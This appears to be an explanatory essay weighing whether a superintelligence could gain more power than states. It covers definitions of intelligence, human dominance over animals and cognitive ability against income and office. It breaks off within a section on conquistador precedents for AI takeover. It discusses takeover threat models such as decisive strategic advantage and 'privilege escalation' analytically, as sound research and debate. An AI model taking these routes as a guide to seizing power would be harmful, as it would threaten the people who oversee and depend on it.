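# How Powerful Would a Superintelligence Be?

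## What do "superintelligence" and "power" mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people, and large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. Several researchers argue that one could gain more power than any person, state or species has held, though they differ on how much more. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once told interviewers that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power", according to the online introduction *Superintelligence FAQ*. Legg is also one of fourteen co-authors on a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which states that artificial superintelligence (ASI) "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The two remarks are just about compatible. A superintelligence could be stronger than any state and still be far from all-powerful,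 or it could be no stronger than existing states.

### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* framed most later discussion. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, phrases his definition as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The words "virtually all" exclude machines that beat people at only one thing, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

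Bostrom's wording leaves open whether the system has to beat one gifted person or a whole institution. Genewein and colleagues (June 2026, since revised) choose the institution. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system about as capable as the median person across most cognitive tasks. To define ASI (artificial superintelligence), they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, which rules out building a superintelligence first and handing it the problem. An ASI reliably does better than that group and works perhaps ten times faster or more. This is a very high bar, because a system that meets it does in a year or less what an entire research field or a large corporation does in a decade.

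Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on his book. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and grows stronger with more members or better organisation. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom required the whole to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so ordinary companies do not qualify. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

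A system's form affects what it does well. The reading-group notes point out that a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thought the difference would not last, because each form could eventually bring about the others. He also expected digital minds to have an advantage over biological ones, because their components run about ten million times faster than neurons and anyone with the hardware can copy them. An ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it could well be fast, collective and better in quality at once.

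In late 2026 AI exceeded human performance in many respects but, in Genewein and colleagues' judgement, was not yet general enough to count as AGI. Their examples of recent work by AI systems include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that proof-checking software can verify. AI also translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another AI system found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the repairs. Some of the results are provisional, including "candidate" refutations of a well-known conjecture in computer science, and work at this level still required a great deal of computing power. All the examples are technical, and none involves winning an election, running a company or commanding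 people.

### Intelligence

Both definitions compare a machine with people, so they don't explain what it would mean to be, say, far above any human institution. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on this comparison. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

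To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter used a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An *agent* acts, and an *environment* returns an observation and a *reward*, a number that marks how good the agent's situation is. In their simplest example, two coins are tossed repeatedly, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. They hold that seemingly any game, problem or test can be described this way.

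The score adds up the total reward that the agent can expect in every environment a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as part of intelligent behaviour. Number series questions in IQ tests also rely on this rule. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

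An IQ score measures a person relative to other people, whereas the Legg-Hutter score is absolute. It has a known maximum, reached by AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. The score also rewards breadth of ability. Legg and Hutter say that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still play formidably, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for the game, would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

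According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure's major downside is that nobody can apply it directly to a real agent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the tie between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The second objection is more serious for questions of power, because human society is a single, complex environment, and an agent could in principle do badly in it while scoring highly in others.

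Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success. Intelligence, on their view, means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if they turn out badly. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" for each, and hands over the note if the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A dim player who has missed the pattern and happens to say no survives by "dumb luck". Legg and Hutter also observe that if survival or number of offspring were the test of intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

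*Intelligence* is the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situations. *Cognitive ability* is narrower and refers to what reasoning and IQ tests measure in people. Legg and Hutter report that these tests are stable and predict academic performance well, but experts disagree about whether they measure all of intelligence or only part of it.

### Power

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes one chooses, even when others resist. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of power, and Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* applies this distinction to AI. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while *power-over* is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer and grows rich from it gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. A dictator's power-over, by contrast, comes at the expense of the dictator's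 subjects.

Much of the writing on AI and power uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Money and general-purpose technology both fit. Bales observes that this is plainly power-to, and uses the point to challenge the argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose power. The second premise is true of illegitimate power over others but not of power-to, so the argument is invalid as it stands.

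The argument can still be repaired. Land, money and easily obtained minerals are limited, so an AI system that acquired them could leave less for everyone else. It could also use what it had to control people, or to reshape the world in ways that left them in a worse position. These claims about what would happen need evidence. Bales himself concludes that the most radical losses of human power would require extremely strong AI systems, and he calls the case for expecting such systems speculative.

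Having power is also different from using it. Bales draws on an account by the political philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a master who never gives an order still has power over a slave. Likewise, AI systems that ran armies and financial markets and could not be held accountable would have power over people even if they never used it. The claim that a superintelligence could become more powerful than any state is about the power it could have, not whether it would want or use that power.

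### The argument from intelligence to power

The case for the claim has four premises:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
2. More intelligence brings more ability to gain resources and control.
3. The gap in intelligence would be large enough to outweigh a weak starting position.
4. No physical limit and no opponent would prevent it.

Support for the four is uneven. On whether machines can far surpass people, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least counting collectives of AI systems. They estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) grows about tenfold a year, but say current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

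A new AI system starts with no property or office and runs on machines that belong to somebody else. Even a very intelligent system will stay weak unless extra intelligence adds a lot to an agent's power. To prevail over everyone who might resist, it must also reach what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. It must do so within the limits of physics and computation, several of which Genewein and colleagues list.

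The ideas behind this argument were developed separately. Genewein and colleagues count Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* among the first discussions of what thinking machines would mean for society. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained how a machine might get far ahead of people. A machine that was better than its makers at designing machines would design a better one still, which would do the same again, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connects intelligence to power in the MIRI essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He compares the claws and teeth of prehistoric predators with the human brain, three pounds of unappetising grey tissue that he counts among the most powerful things known. Bostrom's book combined these ideas into a systematic case.

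The latest full statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. Besides the four premises, that conclusion depends on what the AI would be trying to do.

### The problem of definition

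How informative the premise about resources and control is depends on what "intelligence" means in it. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation about his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

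He conceded too much, because Stalin reached his goals in one environment, from one starting position, while the Legg-Hutter measure averages over a vast number of environments. The story of the $10 notes shows why one good outcome proves little. But a milder form of the worry remains. In most situations, resources and control help an agent reach its goals, so anything better at reaching goals in general will, other things equal, be better at getting resources and control. The premise is then true by definition, or close to it. But we can't infer from it how large the effect is, and the question becomes whether AI will have this kind of intelligence at all.

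Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, warns readers not to think of "artificial book smarts". Reason's hostile review of the book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise. Google Maps, for example, can predict how long a commute will take but cannot clear the traffic. The objection is logically fair, because a definition cannot turn a predictor into an agent. The review's description of language models as "prediction without steering" has held up less well, given that AI systems rewrite codebases and draft repairs to operating systems.

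Much of an ASI's power similarly follows from Genewein and colleagues' definition of the term. A system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually every human activity would also outperform them at fundraising, negotiation and political campaigning. Whether anyone will build such a system is much less certain, since Genewein and colleagues expect that progress may be *jagged*, with systems far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

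Intelligence can instead mean skill at reasoning, or at science and engineering. AI plainly has a good deal of that already. The premise is then an ordinary factual claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. Patel notes that the most powerful people in the world are not the best at abstract reasoning, and he traces their power to authority and trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), want to split "intelligence" into capability and power, and expect people to keep control of very capable machines. Only evidence can settle whether species, people and groups with more cognitive ability have gained power over those with less, and by how wide a margin.

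An argument can fail if it changes from one meaning of a term to another partway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophic risk from AI makes this mistake. They say its claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence requires *general* intelligence, while its claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires only *instrumental* intelligence, so the two cannot be joined as premises. Häggström (2021) defends the case against them, and their dispute is largely about goals. The same mistake is easier to make about power. Superhuman results in mathematics and programming are good evidence of cognitive ability in those fields. Someone who cites them to show that machines are becoming far more intelligent than people, and then relies on the broad definition to conclude that such machines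 will be good at gaining control, has assumed that ability in those fields extends to gaining control, which is the step that most needs evidence.

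## Did intelligence give humans power over other species?

Humans are the best-known evidence that cognitive ability leads to control. People are slower and weaker than many other animals, yet they now decide what happens to most of them. If better brains explain this, machines with better minds than ours might gain the same kind of power over us. But only one species has gained such power, and researchers disagree about how it did.

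### The argument from human dominance

Yudkowsky's version, in his MIRI essay, begins with a stalemate between predators and prey. Whenever one species evolved a new defence, such as a shell or venom, another evolved a way round it. No animal dominated land, sea and sky at once. Humans entered this contest with no armour or venom, and with fingers too weak to break a tree. An observer would have said they could never work metal, because their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt it. Yudkowsky tells the story to answer people who ask where an AI system would get money, or who say intelligence is no match for a gun. Early humans had no money or guns, and their descendants invented both.

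Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calls the same worry the *gorilla problem*. The Cato Institute's review of his book *Human Compatible* gives his definition of the problem as whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what people allow. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell attributes human control over other species to intelligence. He treats this claim as common knowledge, but it is the part of his argument that critics dispute.

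In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord among those who argue from humanity's dominant position. He finds the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI systems.

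Chimpanzees and crows are also counterexamples, because if power rose steadily with intelligence, the cleverest animals after humans ought to have a visible share of it. Lions and leopards fairly often kill the chimpanzees that live alongside them, according to the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Crows and their relatives appear to solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), and they don't control their surroundings either.

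More intelligent animals may have a better chance of staying alive. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) cites a 2007 study in which bird species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates in the wild. Extra intelligence seems to help many animals a little, but in the human lineage it accompanied an enormous gain in power. This pattern makes it seem more likely that power jumps once intelligence passes a threshold than that it rises steadily with intelligence.

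Klotz challenges the value of intelligence on other grounds. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything resembling general intelligence. This is a fair point about survival, but horseshoe crabs don't choose outcomes and bring them about. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant, and his argument doesn't weaken the case based on human power.

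### Cumulative culture

A more damaging objection is that the human brain began growing long before modern behaviour or farming appeared. Post Carbon Institute's *Power in the Pleistocene* describes the brain tripling in size over nearly seven million years, mostly in the past two million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, but Klotz dates the first evidence of modern behaviour, such as symbolic thought and complex toolmaking, to around 77,000 years ago, and estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago. Farming is only about 12,000 years old.

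In his online book *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees. He says technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he credits cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the industrial revolution.

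He means *cumulative culture*, in which each generation inherits knowledge and tools and improves them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for its importance in *The Secret of Our Success*, which another commenter in the same discussion summarises. Chimpanzees beat people on some measures of raw intelligence, including working memory and certain games in which the best strategy is to act at random. But people are far better at learning from a demonstration and at forming large groups, so useful techniques can build up over many lifetimes. For example, most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, though few would have invented them.

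Henrich cites many European explorers who met with disaster in places where hunter-gatherers lived successfully. The explorers were as intelligent as the local people and had European equipment, but they lacked the inherited knowledge of how to live there and couldn't work it out in time. He also describes isolated societies that lost the ability to make complex technology, such as boats, once their population fell below a critical size.

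These cases are good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace inherited knowledge, but poor evidence that intelligence matters little. The explorers were no more intelligent than the people around them, and nobody thinks the societies that lost their boats had become less intelligent. In both cases culture varied while intelligence stayed about the same, so culture was bound to explain the difference. We don't know whether a visitor much more intelligent than everyone else would have learned the local techniques in a week or starved as well, because there is no historical example of one.

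### How early did human power begin?

Chapman's timeline is also wrong, because people had considerable power over other animals long before farming. *The origins of power dynamics, or why chimps can't play baseball* traces the ability to kill from a distance to *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that could probably throw rocks effectively two million years ago. A worked wooden spear found at Clacton in England is 400,000 years old, which is well before modern humans. Next Big Idea Club's *How Energy Built Civilization, and Could Destroy It* attributes the spread of humans beyond the African savannah to toolmaking. By ten thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers could kill and butcher a huge range of animals.

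Simple weapons are still enough against lions. Literary Hub's *How the Feeble Human Biped Came to Dominate the Natural World* describes Maasai herders in East Africa who protect their cattle with wooden fighting sticks and short spears. It also reports that Liana Zanette and colleagues played recordings to large African mammals. Human voices startled the animals almost twice as much as lions' roars did, and lions themselves retreated from the human voices.

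Large animals declined in the late Pleistocene, the last part of the ice ages. Klotz attributes the extinction of the sabre-toothed cats to this decline, since their teeth suited only big prey. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of the decline was caused by hunting and how much by a changing climate. So although it is often taken as a sign of what early hunters could do, the spears and the spread of humans across continents are safer evidence.

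Chapman is therefore wrong if he means that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees until a few thousand years ago. The evidence fits his explanation, that humans gained their power through culture, better than it fits his dates, because spears, fire and cooking are also culture that people had to learn from one another. The early record shows that cumulative culture began much earlier, but not that individual intelligence alone could have given humans this power.

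### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares the minds of apes with those of children young enough that culture has not had much time to shape them. The study included 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children could already talk but were years away from school.

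Herrmann and colleagues compared small children with apes to test two explanations of human abilities. If people have more general intelligence, the children should beat the apes at every task by about the same margin. If people have a special talent for learning from others, the children should do about as well as the apes on physical tasks and better on social ones. Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, spread over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved, judging quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, understanding pointing and other cues, and working out what a person was trying to do.

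| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (reading goals and perceptions) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

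Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The widest gap was in social learning, where the experimenter showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem. In the one task that required using a tool, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the general intelligence explanation. But they caution that the children did better than the chimpanzees on all three causality tasks that required a judgement before the participant touched anything. The distinctive human ability might therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to what people usually mean by intelligence.

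Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half, with years of brain growth ahead. Herrmann and colleagues chose that age deliberately, to test children before schooling had changed them. But a tie at two and a half doesn't establish that human and chimpanzee brains would remain equal at physical reasoning without culture, and nobody could ethically run the experiment to find out. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that a uniform increase in brainpower explains human success.

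### Culture needs a certain kind of mind

Defenders of the original argument can accept all of this and reply that a capacity for culture is itself a feature of the brain. The apes in the study are good evidence for this, because they could take in very little of the human culture around them. They had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them, and had lived in the richest surroundings available to captive apes, yet they solved no more than about a tenth of the social learning problems.

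People are also good at many things that evolution never selected for, such as mathematics, designing computers and planning around the behaviour of millions of strangers. *A model of intelligence* (2018), a blog post that its author labels very speculative, infers from this that our ancestors acquired a general kind of intelligence rather than a set of separate skills. This is plausible but not secure, since every adult who does mathematics learned it from a culture that had been developing it for millennia.

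Brains and culture probably drove each other's growth. According to the commenter, Henrich argues that better ways of processing food allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and that bigger brains supported more culture, which made big brains even more useful. If that is right, neither intelligence nor culture alone gave humans their power.

The dispute is also partly about what "intelligence" means. Carlsmith uses the word for a cluster of abilities, including learning, communicating and cooperating, that he says people apply within an inherited culture. In that sense intelligence did give humans power, but only collectively and over a very long time. The evidence rules out the simpler story in which one species became better at solving problems and promptly took over.

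### From humans to superintelligence

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the human rise cannot be repeated. He identifies two "zero-to-one" steps that separate people from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which made science possible, and technology that builds on earlier technology. A species can go from having no physics to having physics only once. It can improve its theories after that, but Vinding expects the improvements to matter less than the first step did. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot understand anything abstractly. People can think abstractly, so by this argument a superintelligence would not be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

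In a separate critique, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. People might then improve their machines more quickly, but they would start with the ones they had.

Today's AI systems, however, start with much of the culture that humanity took thousands of generations to accumulate, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. A reply in the forum discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* gives the example of Wikipedia, which fits in 20 gigabytes. Since this slow accumulation has already happened, the long delay Chapman describes is a weak reason to expect a long delay for AI.

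A superintelligence would inherit human knowledge, but people would have that knowledge too. Humans had no such rival when they pulled ahead of chimpanzees, who lacked cumulative culture. A superintelligence would face eight billion people with libraries, laboratories and armies, and it would have to use shared knowledge better than they do or add to it faster. It would also lack whatever people know but have never written down. The explorers lacked knowledge of this kind, even though they came from a society with plenty of books.

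Vinding's list of steps may also be incomplete. A developer can copy an AI system exactly, with everything it has learned, but people cannot copy a trained skill from one brain to another. It is unknown whether this is another zero-to-one step or only a faster version of teaching. The forum post about chimpanzees and leopards calls it a "genuinely open question" whether there is a further divide above human intelligence, and it is hard to say more from a single precedent.

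Vinding also uses chess to argue that the best humans may already be close to the ceiling. Chess players have ratings that predict the results of their games. A beginner starts at around 300, the highest human rating is 2882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3600. The best human is about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below perfect play. But by Vinding's own figures, a player 700 points behind wins about 1.5% of the time, so a gap that is small compared with the whole range of ability can still mean losing almost every game.

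The human case supports the claim that an agent with a weak body and no weapons or money can end up in control of stronger ones. It also gives some reason to think that a modest difference between minds can eventually produce a huge difference in power, since toddlers and chimpanzees do equally well on half of the tests. It does not support the popular claim that a machine as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would have the same power over us, because nobody knows how to measure the two gaps on one scale, and the chimpanzees had no culture to defend themselves with. It also does not suggest that a single system could take over quickly, because no single human ever took over from the chimpanzees.

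Vinding's conclusion that later gains must matter less is also doubtful. He says most of the growth in human power came after the first humans appeared, though they already had roughly the same potential to learn language and science as people today. Since then, people have gone from gathering food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year. Much of this was what he calls merely quantitative improvement, and it was enough to give some human societies overwhelming power over others.

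## Do cleverer people and better-equipped groups gain power over others?

Intelligence seems less closely linked to power among people than between species. Patel, who traces power to authority and trust, says that physicists do not run the world. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of Americans see their government as legitimate and that government gives its president authority, not because he can outthink everyone else. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because their designers meant them to reward little besides strategic reasoning.

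The online essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* explains why this kind of power is hard to win by thinking. It calls this "keyholder" power, because some locks open for only one person. For example, a billionaire's bank responds to the billionaire's signature, and a kingdom accepts the heir to the throne. Intelligence instead helps people get access that nobody meant to give them, as a hacker does. The author thinks such jumps in power are rare among humans, and that power usually grows in proportion to how much someone already has.

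If Patel is right, tests of cognitive ability should be poor at predicting who reaches the top. There is a lot of data on this, but most of it is about money and jobs, which are only part of power.

### Ability, income and office

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects the results of meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. These results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two things do not rise or fall together.

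| Outcome | Correlation with cognitive ability | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Level of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Productivity of the group one leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Ability matters most in education and least in dealing with other people, which much of power depends on, but the negotiation figure comes from only 862 people. Cognitive ability predicts income about as well as parents' income does, with a correlation of 0.20 for each. Most studies still find an effect of ability after allowing for the parents' education, jobs and earnings, so it isn't simply a sign of a privileged home. Part of the link may arise because some universities and employers select people by their test scores.

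A correlation across a whole population may not hold at the top. Sweden has unusually good evidence on this, because for decades its army tested almost every young man. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is 115 on the usual IQ scale. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean.) The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

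This result supports Patel, but it may be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no such plateau among Finnish conscripts. The two countries look very similar until the top tenth of earners, where the Finnish curve gets steeper. Terviö considered whether the countries count earnings differently, or whether some future top earners in Sweden had not tried hard on the test, but he called the discrepancy a mystery. A later paper he wrote with two colleagues added Norway. The economist Tyler Cowen (2024) quotes its abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top*, on his blog Marginal Revolution. According to the abstract, the top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway score about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost no top earners have very low scores, though some high-scoring men earn very little.

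Company bosses come closer to holding power, since they give orders. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched army records for 1.3 million Swedish men with company registers and found 26,000 chief executives. The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability at age 18, and was taller than 74% of them. So among chief executives at least, cognitive ability counts for more than height, whereas Patel suggests in passing that extreme power may be even less correlated with reasoning ability than with height.

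The most important trait was a rating that army psychologists gave after an interview, for qualities such as persistence, initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company boss scored higher on it than 92% of men. Even so, more than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combination of all three traits than he did. For every man who ran a large company, over a hundred men with such traits were lower-level managers. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. The traits also explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

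Patel's claim is mostly about political power, and the Swedish records cover politicians too. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that male mayors had cognitive scores 0.68 standard deviations above the average man's, and male members of parliament about 0.84. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. Elected politicians also scored well above their own siblings, so family background can't account for most of the difference. But doctors scored higher than any group of politicians, and academic economists and political scientists had very high cognitive scores but some of the lowest leadership ratings. Mayors also scored lower than members of parliament, though Dal Bó and colleagues say Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

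Patel is therefore right that the most powerful people are not the best reasoners. But reasoning may still matter, because people in powerful positions score well above average and few of them have low scores. Sweden is a stable democracy where parties and voters choose who governs, so the results might be different where a ruler inherits office or takes it by force.

### Why the human range is a poor guide

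None of this says much about a mind far outside the human range. Take Strenze's correlation of 0.2 between ability and income. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is

predicted income = 0.2 × ability.

With a correlation of 0.2, someone one standard deviation above average in ability should, on average, be a fifth of a standard deviation above average in income. That would be about the 58th percentile if incomes followed a bell curve. Ability is associated with only 4% of the variation in income (the square of the correlation), and the rest is associated with other factors. If we picked one person with an IQ of 115 and another with an IQ of 100, the first would earn more only about 56% of the time.

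Extending the line to ten standard deviations above average, an IQ of 250, gives a predicted income two standard deviations above average, around the 98th percentile. By this formula, a mind far beyond any that has ever existed would earn about as much as a successful surgeon. There is no reason to believe this prediction, or a much higher one made by bending the line upwards, because nobody has data on anyone that far above average. Even among eight billion people, a bell curve would put the cleverest only a little over six standard deviations above average. The Swedish data stop much earlier. As Dal Bó and colleagues explain, the army's highest score covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the cleverest man in Sweden would get the same score as anyone else in the top 4%.

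IQ scores only rank people against one another, so a machine that did better than everyone would have no particular score.

A low correlation also doesn't prove that ability has a weak effect, because the correlation depends on how much people differ in ability compared with everything else that affects income, such as wealth, health, family and luck. If ability varied ten times as much, while the slope stayed at 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise from 0.2 to about 0.9. Ability would then account for most of the differences in income, though each extra point would raise income by no more than before.

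We don't know whether the slope would stay the same at higher levels of intelligence. It could flatten, because even a very clever official has to wait for other people's signatures. It could also steepen if enough intelligence opened up methods that no human can use. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* tentatively suggests that a large enough lead over everyone else would allow sudden jumps in power, but warns that these may get harder as people secure more of the world against unauthorised access. It also suggests that experience may bias both sides' judgement. World leaders may underrate intelligence because they have spent their lives around power that comes from authorised access, while the self-taught outsiders who worry about superintelligence may overrate it.

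### Clever nations

Patel's second argument is about groups. He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well nations do. Patel's explanation is that much of the benefit of one person's ability goes to others, because people in a society with higher average ability save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to make things like semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

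Critics doubt that the national figures can support such strong conclusions. For many poor countries, the averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since wealthier countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which can raise test scores. Finland shows how quickly an average can change. According to Terviö, the average score on the Finnish army's nine-point scale rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 just before the army seems to have reset the scale in 1996. That is a rise of about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, in well under a generation. Genes do not change that fast, so something about life in Finland must at least have made people better at the tests.

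The British example has the same difficulty. Nobody measured the intelligence of eighteenth-century Britons or the people they conquered, and there is no good reason to think the two groups differed much in natural ability. Britain had more engineers, more capital and institutions that put inventions to use. Spillovers are still a plausible reason why studies of individuals understate what intelligence does for a group. They matter for AI because a system that ran as thousands of cooperating copies could keep benefits that a human inventor loses to other people. Patel expects automated firms, not a lone schemer, to outcompete everyone else.

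### Three conquests

History also has cases in which a few people rapidly gained power over millions. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He was responding to the view that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls the picture of military conflict behind this view simplistic. Europe's technological lead was still fairly small, so he thinks a modest advantage can be enough. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

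Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. His first attempt to control the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, failed, and the Spaniards took heavy losses fighting their way out at night. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and started a general uprising. Smallpox then killed many people on all sides. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault in May 1521. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

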